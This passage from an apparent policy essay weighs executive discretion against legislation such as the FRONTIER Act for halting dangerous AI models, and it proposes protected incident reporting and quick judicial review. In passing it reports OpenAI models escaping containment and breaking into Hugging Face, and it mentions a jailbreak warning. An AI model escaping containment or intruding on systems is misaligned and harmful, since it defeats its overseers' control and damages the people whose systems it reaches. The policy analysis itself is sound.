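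Opponents also argue that mandatory review would keep useful tools from defenders. Hugging Face turned to a Chinese model running on its own computers to counter the July breach, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI models escaped containment, hacked major AI application library* (2026). Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, called for "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere", and OpenAI argued that capable models help security teams find weaknesses before attackers do, as Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports. Both companies profit from wide access, but they are right that a defender who can't get an American model will look for another one.

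This is a strong objection to a blanket ban but a weaker one to review in general. A statute could let vetted defenders use a model while officials finish testing it. It could also require any emergency order to exempt those defenders unless their access was the danger. The June order had no such exemption for its first two weeks.

### What could go wrong with discretion

An administration can use a vague safety power against a company it dislikes. Basu calls Amodei a "MAGA bogeyman", and Anthropic was already in a public fight with the Pentagon when Commerce took its models offline. The hostility doesn't prove that politics caused the order. Three months after the order, Amodei signed the September commitment at the White House, and Anthropic then worked with officials on the cryptography findings. A defender of executive action can fairly say that the hostility did not stop the two sides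 from cooperating.

The safety problem remains even if officials acted in good faith. When the reasons for an order are secret, people who distrust the administration will suspect a grudge and may take a real warning less seriously. Favouritism can also leave a friendly company's dangerous model on sale. That mistake is harder to catch, because the favoured company won't sue. A statute can't make officials impartial, but regular outside reports on every large developer would make it easier to notice when officials had ignored a danger.

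Discretion may also make companies less willing to report problems. In June, Amazon warned about a jailbreak, and the order against Anthropic, a company Amazon had invested in, followed within about a day. The next partner to find a flaw might tell only the developer, or wait until the developer had fixed it before reporting it more widely. If the NSA did ask for the cryptography pause, a laboratory may also conclude that reporting a discovery means losing control of its research.

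So far the evidence for this effect is weak. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in five weeks after the June order, and both companies reported the cryptographic weaknesses, but neither case was a hard test of candour. Hugging Face had already made the intrusion public, and the weaknesses were too important to hide. A moderately embarrassing flaw known to only a few employees would be a better test, but outsiders rarely hear of such flaws.

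Compulsory reporting can also make companies less candid. A company that must report every incident it has "good reason to believe" occurred may look less closely for incidents, and its lawyers may worry about how its reports will be used. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI the same week the company published its detailed account of the break-in. The FRONTIER Act adds a further difficulty, because developers would report incidents to the under secretary, whom the commerce secretary must consult before stopping a model.

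Pilots can report safety problems to NASA, which can't punish them, and Congress could set up something similar for AI. A developer that searched its records properly and promptly reported an unintentional failure could avoid a fine, while one that hid the failure would face a large one. People whose systems the AI agents had damaged could still sue. Hiding a failure would then be riskier than reporting it, though developers would still have some reason to stay quiet, since bad publicity can do more harm than a fine.

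### Which combinations work best?

The easiest combination is for Congress to write the present arrangement into law, funding CAISI and requiring officials to publish their procedures while leaving participation voluntary. This would keep the channel that worked for cryptography, and a president who opposes mandatory rules might accept it. It would do almost nothing about a developer that declined to take part, or about an internal model that a developer chose not to disclose.

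The FRONTIER Act covers more of the dangers because it adds mandatory disclosure and outside review to an emergency power. Under the July text, a mistaken stop could still do a lot of harm, since a judge could do little about a provisional order. The text also includes too little on containing models during tests, and its incident list probably would not have covered the cryptography findings.

A better combination would keep that structure and make four changes:

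- Developers would have to isolate dangerous tests, search their own records for failures, and tell the government about any discovery that seriously threatened public security, even if the model had behaved as intended.
- A civilian office without power to punish developers would receive the reports. It would pass imminent dangers to the secretary at once and bring in the NSA where its expertise was needed.
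- An independent investigator would examine serious incidents with a legal right to documents, and would publish what it safely could.
- A judge would review an emergency order within days and read any classified evidence in private.

These changes answer most of the objections to both routes. Officials could still act within hours and on secret intelligence. Companies would have more reason to report, and a mistaken order would end sooner. The early review matters most if the worked example is right, because officials acting on sensible but imperfect evidence will often stop harmless models.

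The design has drawbacks. A separate reporting office might be slow to recognise an emergency, and a judge without technical staff might defer to the government. The design would also need more specialists than the government now employs. An official with bad motives could still do real damage in the first few days, which is hard to avoid under any system that lets somebody act before a hearing.

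Even together, Congress and the President would have no power over a foreign developer that publishes a dangerous model's weights. The government could only warn people and help them fix their systems before attackers used the model. To do that, it needs companies to tell it early what their own models can do, and it needs defenders to already have access to good models.
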